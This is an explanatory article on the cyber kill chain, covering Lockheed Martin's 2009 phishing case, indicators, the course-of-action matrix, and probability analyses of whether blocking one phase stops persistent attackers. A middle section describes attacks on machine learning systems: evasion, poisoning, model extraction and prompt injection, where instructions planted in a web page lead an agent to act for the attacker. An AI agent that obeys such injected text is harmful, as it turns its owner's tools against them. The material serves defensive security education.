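# The cyber kill chain, campaign analysis and attacks on machine learning systems

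## Cyber intrusions and the evidence they leave

An attack is one attempt by an adversary against one target, whether or not it succeeds. An intrusion is an attack that tries to enter a computer network and act from inside it, most often to steal information. The cyber kill chain divides a single intrusion into ordered phases, each depending on the ones before it, so that defenders can see where they could have noticed or stopped the attacker. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin proposed the model in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* while working at the American defence company Lockheed Martin. In campaign analysis, analysts link many attacks over months or years to learn how an adversary works and what it wants. Both methods were developed for company and government networks, and researchers have since looked for equivalents for attacks on machine learning systems. Both also depend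 on the traces that attackers leave behind.

### An intrusion by email

On 3 March 2009 Lockheed Martin's incident team noticed a suspicious email addressed to five people on the company's network. It concerned nominations for the technical committees of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, and had a nomination form attached as a PDF. It bore the name of an AIAA employee but came from a Yahoo account. Deceptive messages like this are called phishing. This one was carefully targeted, because all five recipients had received similar emails before.

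The PDF contained an exploit, code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. This one was in Adobe Acrobat, the program that opens PDFs. Adobe had described the flaw publicly on 19 February but did not release a patch, the update that repairs it, until 10 March, so no patch was available on the day of the email. A vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day.

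When a recipient opened the PDF, the exploit would decrypt an installer hidden in the file, save it to disk as "fssm32.exe" and run it. The exploit would also display the harmless nomination form that the email had promised. The installer would then unpack a backdoor, a program that gives an outsider continuing access to a machine, and put it in the Internet Explorer folder as "IEUpd.exe", a name that a technician might take for a browser update. The backdoor would send regular "heartbeat" signals, as valid web requests, to a server that the attackers controlled.

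An attacker directs a compromised system through a command and control channel, or C2. The compromised system usually has to open this channel itself, by connecting from inside the network to a server outside. The attacker can then type commands as if sitting at the victim's desk.

Lockheed Martin's defences stopped the real intrusion before it got that far. Had it succeeded, the usual next step would have been exfiltration, in which the intruder collects files, encrypts them and sends them out. The intruder may also use the first machine just to reach others, which is called lateral movement.

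Attackers have since come to rely less on email to get in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the investigations that the security firm Mandiant carried out in 2025. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions and through voice phishing, in which they talk an employee or a help desk into granting access, in 11%. Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 14% a year earlier according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). These figures cover one firm's cases, not a sample of all intrusions. Backdoors are still widely used and made up 36% of the malware families that Mandiant saw, far more than any other type.

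### The advanced persistent threat

The sender of the 2009 email was what the industry calls an advanced persistent threat, or APT. The term refers to people rather than a type of malware. Hutchins and colleagues use it for trained, well-funded groups that spend years trying to obtain sensitive economic, proprietary or national security information. Much of the security industry had instead developed to fight viruses and worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone directing them. Anti-virus software had reduced that automated risk considerably.

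Official warnings about the newer kind of adversary began in June and July 2005, when the British and American governments' computer security centres described targeted emails that installed hidden programs to steal information. *Business Week* reported in 2008 that intruders had taken rocket designs from NASA and other government networks without anyone noticing. The same year, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a congressional subcommittee about intrusions in 2007 at the Departments of Defense, State and Commerce.

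Hutchins and colleagues thought that standard incident response failed against such groups because it rested on the assumptions that the response starts after a machine has been compromised and that the compromise came from a fixable flaw.

The second assumption underlies patching. When the paper was written, large organisations could already patch all their machines centrally, which had removed the easiest ways in. The APT groups still got in by writing their own malware, which anti-virus products did not recognise, and by using zero-days, for which no patch exists. Sometimes an intruder needs no software flaw, only a user willing to run a program or a system setting that runs it automatically.

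The first assumption limits the evidence a team collects. A team that begins with an infected machine sees the backdoor and its traffic. It removes the backdoor, rebuilds the machine and closes the case, often without working out how the attacker chose the recipients, built the file or delivered it. Unlike an ordinary criminal, who might go elsewhere, an APT group comes back. If it uses a different installer and a different backdoor, the little that the team learned last time is of no use. Clean-up also does nothing about the damage from an infected laptop that has already left the building.

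Recent figures support much of this diagnosis. According to Kutscher, attackers first exploited flaws an average of seven days before a patch was released. In espionage cases, the median dwell time, the period for which an intruder goes unnoticed, was 122 days. Mandiant found an average of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor installed on network equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, the record of how it got in has been gone for most of a year.

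Patching still matters, because exploits have been the most common way in for six years running, and Mandiant continues to tell its clients to patch quickly. Hutchins and colleagues argue against relying on patching and clean-up alone when the same adversary is going to try again.

### Indicators, and the habits behind them

If the adversary will return, any evidence it leaves behind is worth keeping. Analysts record this evidence as indicators. Hutchins and colleagues define an indicator as any piece of information that objectively describes an intrusion, and they distinguish atomic, computed and behavioural indicators.

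An atomic indicator is a single fact that would lose its meaning if broken up further, such as an email address or an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. The atomic indicators from the email of 3 March included the sender's Yahoo address, the IP address the sender had used to connect to Yahoo, the IP address of the C2 server, and CVE-2009-0658, the Acrobat flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

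Analysts derive computed indicators from the data in an incident. The most common is a hash, a short string that a mathematical function produces from the contents of a file. Identical files have identical hashes whatever their names, so analysts could use a hash of "fssm32.exe" to recognize the same installer in a later email even if the attacker had renamed it, but not if the attacker had changed a single byte. A regular expression, which is a formula for matching patterns in text, allows for more variation and could match any web request in the format that the backdoor uses.

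A behavioural indicator combines atomic and computed indicators to describe what the intruder does, often with quantities and conditions. In an example paraphrased from the Lockheed Martin paper, the intruder first uses a backdoor whose traffic matches a certain pattern, at a certain rate, to a certain IP address. Once access is secure, the intruder replaces it with a second backdoor that has a certain hash.

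| Kind of indicator | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One fact that cannot usefully be divided | The IP address of a C2 server |
| Computed | A value or pattern derived from incident data | The hash of an installer |
| Behavioural | A combination of the other two, with conditions | One backdoor at first, then a second with a known hash |

When analysts find an indicator, they load it into their detection tools. Investigating a match usually gives them new indicators, which they load in turn. Hutchins and colleagues warn that this cycle works equally well with a bad indicator. A team that does not check where its indicators came from can end up pursuing the wrong group or investigating innocent activity.

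Defenders can also use some traces to infer actions they did not see. The harmless form inside the 2009 PDF was an exact copy of one on the AIAA's website, so somebody had visited that site beforehand to look for a document that aerospace engineers would trust.

Some indicators go out of date faster than others. An attacker can rent a new server in minutes, and malware that runs only in a computer's memory leaves no file on the disk to hash. Kutscher concludes that fixed indicators are no longer enough and advises defenders to also watch for unusual behaviour, such as bulk requests for data or odd access to network equipment.

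An adversary's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the habitual way of working that lies behind the individual traces. They are more general than behavioural indicators, which may be tied to one particular pattern of traffic and one particular file. For example, a group's TTPs might include taking a genuine document from an organisation that its targets respect and hiding a backdoor behind it. Analysts group attacks into campaigns largely because one email is not enough to establish a habit.

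### Why it is a chain

The phrase "kill chain" comes from the American military, particularly from its efforts to bomb moving targets. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that early in the next century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The remark became an unofficial slogan. Others later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), and people were already calling the sequence a kill chain when that article appeared.

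The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, sets out the six steps:

1. Find: sensors detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix: analysts confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to act.
3. Track: sensors keep it under continuous watch.
4. Target: staff decide what effect they want, choose a weapon, check the legal limits and the risk to bystanders, and obtain approval. This can take longer than any other step.
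5. Engage: the commander orders the strike and the crew carries it out.
6. Assess: observers establish whether it worked and whether to strike again.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example of a fast kill chain from the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater. The chain was fast but failed to kill Hussein, whom American soldiers captured alive that December.

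Hutchins and colleagues say the process is a chain because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". For example, a bomber cannot strike a target that nobody has located. The process is a little more flexible than the word "chain" suggests, though. Air Force doctrine allows steps to run in parallel, and if the sensors lose a target, the staff go back to "fix", or even to "find", and resume from there.

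The Air Force used the six steps to find gaps in its surveillance and strengthen its own chain, whereas a defender wants to break the attacker's. Researchers on roadside bombs had already mapped the bombers' chain, from raising money to setting off the device, and looked for places to intervene at each link. Hutchins and colleagues did the same for intrusions and replaced the six military steps with seven phases, from the attacker's research on the target to the intended theft or damage.

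### Machine learning systems and four ways to attack them

A machine learning system is a trained model together with its data, interfaces, tools and surrounding software. The model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the outputs fit the examples. The owner then deploys the model. Users send inputs through a query interface and receive answers, such as a label from a spam filter or text from a large language model.

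Language models usually receive standing instructions from the developer, known as the system prompt. Some systems retrieve documents from a database or the web and add them to the user's question. Others connect the model to tools such as a browser or a command line. A system that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal is called an agent.

Machine learning systems run on ordinary computers, which an intruder can break into by conventional means. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity and covers attacks that exploit the way models depend on data and statistics. Many of these attacks don't require entry to the owner's network. The attacker may need only access to the public query interface or control of a web page that the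 system will read.

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. In one experiment, a classifier misread road signs after researchers put black and white stickers on them.

Poisoning means planting data that corrupts what a model learns or what it later retrieves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for interference with training, but the definition above also covers planting a false document in a database that the system searches to answer a question.

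Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers to many queries. Vassilev and colleagues again define the term more narrowly, as learning a model's architecture or parameters, although they say an attacker can reconstruct only a different model that performs about as well. Kutscher mentions "distillation attacks" of this kind as a threat to companies with valuable models.

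Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker. It works because the developer's instructions and the outside material both reach the model as text through the same channel. An attacker can therefore put a command in a web page, and if the model reading the page is an agent, it may carry out the command with whatever tools its owner has given it.

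## The seven phases of the kill chain

Hutchins and colleagues published the kill chain in 2011. Its seven phases are reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The phases are in this order because they think an intruder has to first build something that will cross a boundary the defender trusts, then establish a presence on the other side, and finally act from there.

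The division into phases is partly a matter of judgement. Cloppert had earlier described an attack in six phases in *Security Intelligence*, a series of articles for SANS, a security training organisation. In that version, installing a backdoor was part of the compromise, and the last phase was exfiltration. The 2011 model makes installation a separate phase and replaces exfiltration with the broader "actions on objectives", which also covers intruders who want to alter data or shut systems down.

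### Preparing the attack

In reconnaissance, the first phase, the attacker chooses a target and researches it. Hutchins and colleagues mention attackers who search conference proceedings and mailing lists for email addresses, social relationships and details of particular technologies. This research gives the attacker a list of people to write to, a subject they will find believable and some idea of what software those people use.

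Some of this research leaves traces on the target's servers. Corelight, a company that sells network monitoring, lists connection logs, requests to web servers and lookups in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into IP addresses. But someone who downloads a brochure to prepare an attack creates the same log entry as a customer. Cloppert wrote for SANS that reconnaissance is often indistinguishable from normal activity, and that analysts can rarely match a visit to a later email with confidence. If the attacker uses somebody else's website, as in the AIAA case, the target has no log of it. Defenders therefore usually learn about reconnaissance afterwards, from who received the email and what was in it.

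In weaponization, the attacker combines an exploit with a remote access trojan, a disguised program that lets an outsider control the machine, in a file that can be sent. Attackers typically use an automated tool to make the file, which is often a PDF or Microsoft Office document. This phase draws on reconnaissance because the exploit has to suit the recipients' software and the visible document has to suit the recipients. But an attacker can build the file before choosing the recipients, and Cloppert placed weaponization second "merely for convenience".

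Weaponization happens on the attacker's computers, so the defender cannot watch it but can often recognise the results. Corelight compares the traces in the finished file to the marks that a gun barrel leaves on a bullet. In the PDF of 3 March 2009, the traces included the simple algorithm that hid the installer and the algorithm's 8-bit key, a number with only 256 possible values. Analysts have to take a file apart to find such traces, but can then search for them in other files, including files that carry a different exploit. According to Cloppert, this kind of detection isn't always possible but is highly effective when it is, because attackers often keep the same method of packing their files.

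### Getting in

In the delivery phase, the attacker sends the file to the target. The attacker needs a finished weapon and a way to deliver it, such as an email address found during reconnaissance. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's incident team most often saw APT groups use email attachments, websites and USB drives for delivery.

The attacker's file now has to enter the defender's environment, so defenders have much better evidence than before. An email provides a sender's address, an IP address, a subject line, the message text and the attachment. If a user's browser downloads malicious code from a web page, the network logs may record the page's address, and a team that stores full traffic will have a copy of the code. A USB drive is harder to detect because, as Corelight notes, it generally leaves no evidence on the network at this point. Investigators have to examine the computer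 or learn about the drive from its user.

Exploitation begins when the attacker's code runs. It requires a delivered file and some way of starting it, whether a software flaw, a willing user or an automatic setting. Sometimes the file the user opens is already the backdoor. In other cases, a small piece of code called shellcode runs first and fetches a larger program. Each extra step lowers the attacker's chance of success, but Cloppert's team saw attackers use downloaders that fetched other downloaders before the intended program, possibly out of laziness.

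Evidence of exploitation is mainly on the victim's computer. A host intrusion detection system, which monitors a single machine, can raise an alarm if it detects the exploit or its effects. A zero-day may not trigger an alarm, in which case the defender learns about it only by studying the file.

During installation, the intruder puts a backdoor or remote access trojan on the machine to keep access. The exploit must already have worked, because something has to save and start the new program. Installation usually leaves files whose names, locations and hashes analysts can record. Defenders can see this phase as it happens and long afterwards if they monitor the machine and the malware writes to its disk.

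### Using the access

The command and control phase needs a working backdoor and an open path out of the network, and attackers can't be certain of either. Cloppert mentions some who were stopped by luck because their malware was incompatible with the victim's network. APT malware in particular also relies on a person at the other end to give commands. Some groups responded so reliably that Cloppert suspected they worked in shifts.

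This phase leaves evidence on the network, since almost all remote connections cross the internet. Analysts can record the server's address, the timing of the signals and the format of the requests. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not the connection itself. Corelight points out that if analysts recover the encryption key from the compromised machine, they may be able to read traffic they stored earlier. Defenders can usually see the connection but may not recognise it among thousands of ordinary web requests.

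The intruder achieves the purpose of the attack only in the seventh phase, actions on objectives. The intruder may steal data, corrupt it, make a system unavailable or use the machine to reach others, all of which depend on access gained in the first six phases. This phase can leave plenty of evidence, but the harm has begun by the time it appears. Audit logs may show who opened which files, and network records may show unusual connections between internal machines or large transfers to the outside.

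A second chain can start here. Spring and Illari note in *Building General Knowledge of Mechanisms in Information Security* that the intruder may return to reconnaissance and use a computer the defender still trusts to launch new attacks that may not have been possible from outside.

### The course-of-action matrix

Other people had divided intrusions into phases before 2011. In Corelight's view, this model was different because Hutchins and colleagues matched the phases to things a defender could do. They took six courses of action from American military doctrine on information operations: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. They drew up a table with a row for each phase and a column for each course of action, and filled the cells with examples of defensive tools.

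The difference between denying and disrupting an attack is clearest in the exploitation phase. A patch denies the exploit by removing the flaw. Data execution prevention, which stops a computer from running code in memory reserved for data, disrupts an exploit that has already started. Degrading an attack means slowing it down or making it less effective.

Delivery and command and control have the fullest rows:

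| Phase | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | In-line anti-virus | Queuing | None | None |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Tarpit | DNS redirect | None |

During the delivery phase, an alert employee can notice an odd message and report it. A proxy filter sits between users and the web and blocks pages from forbidden addresses. In-line anti-virus software scans incoming files and removes those it recognises as malicious. Queuing messages delays the attack and gives other checks time to work.

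In the command and control phase, a network intrusion detection system raises an alarm when traffic matches a known pattern, and an intrusion prevention system also cuts the connection. Firewall rules block traffic to listed addresses from the start. A tarpit keeps the connection open but answers extremely slowly. A DNS redirect changes the answer the backdoor gets when it looks up its server's name, so the backdoor connects to a machine chosen by the defender. The defender can then see which computers are infected, and the attacker receives no signal from them.

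The "destroy" column is empty for all seven phases. Hutchins and colleagues do not explain why, but a private company has few lawful ways to destroy an attacker's equipment.

A security team can fill in the same table with its own tools, look for gaps and decide what to buy or build next. Hutchins and colleagues claim that one successful block is enough to defeat an attack, but they still want defences at every phase, because a persistent attacker will change whatever failed last time. A firewall rule can still stop an attacker who has a new zero-day but reuses an old server. They treat how complete the table is as a measure of resilience. That is generous, since a filled cell shows only that the defender has a relevant tool, not that the tool will recognise the next attack or that anyone will respond to its alarm. They do recommend checking the tools against each real attempt and recording,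 for every phase, whether the defender had a way to stop the attacker, could only have detected the activity, or could have done neither.

### Reconstruction and synthesis

Most detections reveal only a little about one phase, and the kill chain gives analysts a list of what else to look for. *Security intrusions as mechanisms* (2017), a Bentham's Gaze blog post about research by Jonathan Spring and Eric Hatleback, describes the phases as a general outline that an investigator fills in for each case. "Delivery", for example, might turn out to be a download from a compromised web page. An investigator who knows how such downloads work knows what kinds of network address to search for, and can then identify the particular page and code.

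What defenders do about an attack depends on when they notice it. MITRE's *Active Defense Strategy for Cyber* (2012), which uses slightly different names for the phases, puts the dividing line at exploitation. Defenders can still keep the adversary from gaining a foothold before that point, but from then on they are responding to an incident.

When analysts detect an intrusion late, they work backwards. If they find a backdoor sending signals to an unknown server, they can assume that the earlier phases succeeded, and they try to reconstruct each one. They look for the program that installed the backdoor, the flaw or user action that let it run, the message or web page that delivered it, and the information the attacker used to choose the victim. Hutchins and colleagues recommend going all the way back because a team that can't reproduce the delivery of one intrusion has little hope of blocking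 the delivery of the next.

Reconstructing an intrusion requires stored network records and people who can examine disks and memory. In a later article for SANS, Cloppert wrote that less experienced teams often get stuck between installation and delivery. They can at least learn which records or tools they lack from where they get stuck. Cloppert called the inability to reconstruct intrusions an organisational failure. Some gaps are nobody's fault, however, because an attacker's visits to other people's websites leave no evidence that the victim can recover.

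When defenders block an attack early in the chain, analysts reconstruct the phases that the attacker completed and also try to establish what would have happened if the block had failed. Hutchins and colleagues call this second task synthesis. It mostly means taking the malware apart, or running it on an isolated machine and watching what it does.

An invented example shows why it is useful to analyse an attack that has already been blocked. A company that makes industrial pumps receives an email with a spreadsheet attached. The mail filter recognises the sender's address from an attack in the spring and blocks the message. The security team could close the case, but an analyst opens the spreadsheet on an isolated computer. An exploit runs, saves a program called "printhelp.exe" and starts a backdoor, which tries to reach a server every twenty minutes. The company's tools have no record of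 either the program or the server.

The analyst adds the program's hash and the server's address to the tools, then searches two months of old network logs for the address. A laptop in the sales department has been connecting to it for three weeks. The salesperson who uses it had picked up the same backdoor from a USB drive at a trade fair, so the backdoor never passed through the mail filter. Without the blocked email, the team would not have known to look. If the attacker writes again from a new email address, the filter may let the message through, but the firewall can now block the backdoor's connection to the server.

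Cloppert's articles describe both benefits. Cloppert wrote for SANS that new indicators may lead analysts to past attacks that nobody noticed, possibly more successful ones. Cloppert also asked how many readers analysed the emails that their anti-virus software had already caught. The software may have recognised an old backdoor, but the copy in the email could contain the address of a new server.

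Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the same point with three attempts by one adversary. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a zero-day exploit against which they have no protection. In March the adversary reuses the exploit but changes the packing and the delivery route, which defeats the defences that worked in December. The defenders still stop the attack, so the block must have come at exploitation or later. By June they have defences at every phase from weaponization to command and control. If they had been satisfied with blocking the December delivery, they would have known nothing about the exploit when it returned in March.

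Synthesis has limits. If the blocked file contains only shellcode that fetches the backdoor from a server, analysts need to obtain the backdoor before the attacker takes the server down. They also can't learn from malware what a human operator would have typed. For the email of 3 March 2009, the Lockheed Martin team recorded indicators for the first six phases and marked the seventh "N/A". Full analysis also takes skilled people a lot of time, and a large company blocks too many emails to study them all. Cloppert recommended it for failed attacks that seem to come from an APT group, so someone has to judge that first.

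### What the model describes

The kill chain describes one intrusion against one defender, in which the attacker sends in malware and then controls it from outside. Spring and Illari define an attack more narrowly, as aimed at exactly one computer, and argue that at that scale the seven steps occur in a straight line. Cloppert, by contrast, allowed some phases to overlap and some of the early ones to change places. Real adversaries usually run several attacks at once, each at a different phase, and sometimes use a noisy but minor attack to hide an important one.

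The model describes activities, not tools. An attacker can easily replace an exploit or a server, but still has to deliver something and make it run. Spring and Illari think this is why the model has stayed useful while software has changed. But it is too abstract to detect anything by itself. Even a small network handles billions of decisions a minute, so computers have to do the detecting, and they need specific patterns to match. The kill chain helps people decide what to do once a computer has found something.

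The model also describes some parts of an attack in more detail than others. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of C2 techniques, notes that Hutchins and colleagues concentrate on the initial intrusion, with separate phases for weaponization, delivery, exploitation and installation. A single phase, actions on objectives, covers everything an intruder does after gaining control, which may take months and involve hundreds of machines. Mandiant's model of the time concentrated instead on what happens after the compromise.

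Analysts have also applied the chain to a case that does not fit these assumptions, the theft of customer data from the American retailer Target in late 2013. The attackers took information on as many as 110 million customers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relied on press reports and outside experts, they first sent infected emails to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor, and stole its login for Target's network. They then used the login to enter the network and put malware on the checkout terminals to copy card data.

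The committee's staff fitted all of this into a single chain, so the weapon and its delivery belong mainly to the attack on Fazio, while exploitation refers to malware recording card swipes at Target. Under the 2011 definitions, copying card data is an action on objectives, not exploitation. Two chains would describe the case better. The first targets Fazio and ends with the theft of a password, and the second targets Target, where a valid login replaces the usual malicious file and exploit. The attackers still needed malware to collect the card data, but apparently not to enter Target's network.

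Dark Reading's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* calls the model "intrusion-centric", which is fair. An attacker can take a website offline by flooding it with traffic, without a backdoor in the victim's network, and an employee who copies files without permission already has access to the network. Even when an intrusion fits the model well, filling in all seven phases tells an analyst how that one attack worked, but not whether the same people have tried before or what else they are after.

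## Whether blocking one phase stops an attack

Hutchins and colleagues used the seven phases to argue about who has the upper hand when an intruder keeps coming back. The conventional view was that the attacker does, because a defender has to protect everything and an attacker needs only one way in. The 2011 paper turned this around. An intruder needs seven things to go right, and a defender needs to spoil only one of them. The argument runs as follows:

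1. An intruder has to complete every phase to reach the objective.
2. One mitigation, at any phase, therefore breaks the chain.
3. A persistent adversary will try again after a failure and will reuse tools and servers to keep the cost down.
4. Defenders who studied the last attempt can recognise whatever the adversary reuses.
5. Attackers therefore have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

The conclusion depends on defenders introducing countermeasures faster than the adversary changes its methods. The paper also claims that one mitigation "breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary", but breaking the chain ends only one attempt. Thwarting the adversary means that later attempts fail too, which depends on what both sides do in between. Later writers sometimes keep only the simpler claim. *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021),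 for example, describes the kill chain as a model in which preventing any stage makes the attack fail.

### What one block does to the odds

A little probability makes the difference clear. Let p₁ be the chance that reconnaissance succeeds, p₂ the chance that weaponization succeeds once reconnaissance has, and so on up to p₇. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇

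Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula to estimate harm from cyberattacks, as part of a method for comparing AI companies' safety thresholds. The formula doesn't require the phases to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier phases having succeeded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each of the seven phases. The chance of completing all seven is about 0.21, so even an attacker who is likely to succeed at each phase fails roughly four times in five. If the defender cuts the attacker's chance at one phase to 0.1, the chance of completing the whole attack falls to about 0.026. This result is the same whichever phase the defender chooses, although a block at the last phase, actions on objectives, leaves an intruder inside the network.

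A persistent attacker will try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability P, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Over 20 attempts, that chance is about 0.99 without the improvement and 0.41 with it. The first success comes, on average, at about the fifth attempt without the improvement and the thirty-eighth with it. The improvement delays the attacker considerably, but one who can make 38 attempts will probably get in.

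What happens during that time matters more than the block itself:

| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance on the first attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every phase at 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| One phase cut to 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.41 |
| One phase cut to 0.1, but the attacker gets round the block from the second attempt on | 0.026 | 0.99 |
| One phase cut to 0.1, and defenders halve the attacker's remaining chance after every failure | 0.026 | 0.05 |

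In the last case, the total would still be about 0.05 even if the attacker kept trying for ever. A defender who blocks the first attempt and changes nothing only delays a persistent attacker. To defeat one, the defender has to learn from each attempt faster than the attacker does.

Treating attempts as independent is also questionable, because the same people make them with the same skills. Suppose a firewall always stops seven attackers out of eight and never stops the eighth. The average chance of success per attempt is still 0.026, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker succeeds within 20 attempts is about 0.12 instead of 0.41. For the eighth attacker it is 0.99. Anterola and colleagues leave this out and use the same phase probabilities for attackers of every skill level. The formula is sound, but its output is not a measurement, because the inputs are, by their own description,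 illustrative guesses that better evidence should replace.

### Phases that attackers skip, repeat or go around

The claim that an intruder must complete every phase is false if "every phase" means all seven. Microsoft acknowledges in its guide to the kill chain that attackers don't always follow every stage. Pols designed a longer kill chain partly for this reason in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a thesis at Leiden University. According to a summary of the work, published on the security site CISO2CISO, the case studies "falsify" the assumption that attackers must succeed at each phase of a fixed sequence. An attacker who bypasses a phase also bypasses any controls the defender put there.

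The best reply is a more modest claim. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a US Department of Defense report on recording intrusions as linked events, states as an axiom that malicious activity has two or more phases that must succeed in succession. It also says that any standard list may include phases that a particular attack doesn't need. On this version, an attacker must complete every phase that the attack requires, which is hard to dispute, but the defender no longer knows in advance which phases those are. For example, a company that relies on catching backdoors as they are installed has no protection against an intruder who doesn't install one. In the arithmetic, a skipped phase has a probability of 1 whatever the defender does.

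Alternative routes weaken a block in a similar way. Anterola and colleagues treat initial access as a choice between phishing and exploiting a vulnerability, either of which is enough. The chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the chances of success for the two routes. If both are 0.8, an attacker who can try both has a 0.96 chance of getting in. Cutting the chance that phishing succeeds to 0.1 only reduces this to 0.82, because the attacker can still exploit a vulnerability.

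A block is therefore most useful at a step that every route has to pass through. The anonymous preprint *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* illustrates this with an attack on ECDIS, the electronic chart display that ships use for navigation. Its model lists the resources an attacker needs at each phase and the alternative ways of getting each one. To prepare, the attacker needs an ECDIS to study. The hardware costs $10,000 to $30,000, but a much cheaper software simulation would also do, so raising the price of the hardware would achieve little. But to deliver the attack, the attacker has to get onto the ship's bridge or bribe somebody who can, because the display has no network connection. This isolation is the ship's main protection, and its owner would need something to replace it before allowing software and chart updates over the internet.

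Attackers can also repeat a phase without restarting the attack. If an intruder has a 0.1 chance of running an exploit but can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is about 0.65. Whether the intruder gets ten tries depends on detection. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021), which draws on tests based on MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques, models an attacker who at each step may advance, stay in place and try again, or set off an alarm that lets the defender push the attack back to an earlier step. The chance of advancing is the raw chance of success multiplied by the chance of avoiding detection.

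Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each try has a raw chance of success of 0.1 and a chance of detection of 0.3. The attacker then gets through before the first alarm about 19% of the time. With no chance of detection, the attacker is certain to get through eventually. Within one attack, as across many, a silent block only slows down a patient attacker, and the defender needs an alarm to do more.

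The kill chain still applies when attackers repeat phases, because an intruder who returns to reconnaissance from inside the network still has to reach the next machine and run something there. Some critics think this repetition makes the model obsolete. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber kill chain is outdated says Carbon Black*, Kellermann of Carbon Black, a security company, calls the chain "no longer relevant because attacks are now iterative". Caltagirone and colleagues draw some of their arrows backwards to show such loops, and the later steps still depend on the earlier ones. Hutchins has also moved away from a strict sequence, in a later model written with Ben Nimmo at Meta. SecurityWeek reports that this model is based on the view that attacks do not proceed in step but still have meaningful things in common.

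Insiders are a more serious problem. *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) quotes Patrick Reidy's judgement that the model is excellent for external attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". An employee who wants to steal files is already inside the network. If they need only two of the seven phases, and each has a 0.8 chance of success, the attack's chance of success is 0.64. The defender can reduce this to 0.08 by cutting the last phase's chance to 0.1, but if that defence fails, the defender can't fall back on the phases the insider skipped.

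Someone who has logged in with a stolen password is in much the same position. Stealing the password required an earlier chain, but that chain may have run through another company's network, as it did in the Target case. If so, the victim's own defences could not have broken it.

Dark Reading concludes that concentrating too much on the kill chain can harm security, because today's attackers thrive between the command-and-control and actions-on-objectives phases. That is a good argument against spending the whole budget on keeping malware out. It doesn't refute the chain's logic, since a control on bulk file copying can stop an outsider, an insider and a password thief alike. But it does count against the 2011 paper's emphasis on moving detection and mitigation to earlier phases if a company takes that as a reason to neglect the last phase.

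### Whether attackers come back and repeat themselves

One block may be enough if the attacker doesn't care much about the target. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish "victims of opportunity", whom an adversary would not spend resources to regain, from "victims of interest", whom it would. The same group can be persistent against one company but not another. They mention a case from the early 1990s in which hackers kept going despite technical countermeasures and attempts to shame them in public, and stopped only after a phone call to their mothers.

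Against persistent attackers, the 2011 argument by Hutchins and colleagues depends on their assertion that adversaries "must re-use tools and infrastructure" for an intrusion to be economical. They give no figures for what an intrusion costs, and they leave the attacker's costs and benefits to future research. Their case study of three attempts in March 2009 does show reuse, but by a single adversary over less than three weeks.

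Broader evidence supports this. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reviews findings that attackers use the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale. Exploit kits, which criminals trade as ready-made packages, were behind millions of attacks, although each kit contained at most five to ten exploits. However, these are mostly mass attackers who can profit from whichever machines remain unpatched, so the evidence shows that reuse works when the attacker doesn't need a particular victim.

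For *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) read more than 500 technical reports and recorded about 350 campaigns by 86 APT groups between 2008 and early 2020. They define a campaign as an attack, or a wave of attacks, first observed on a particular date. Most of the campaigns that exploited software flaws used flaws that were already public. This suggests that even well-funded groups economise, but the support is limited because a victim could have known about a public flaw, and patched it if an update was out, without having seen the group's tools before.

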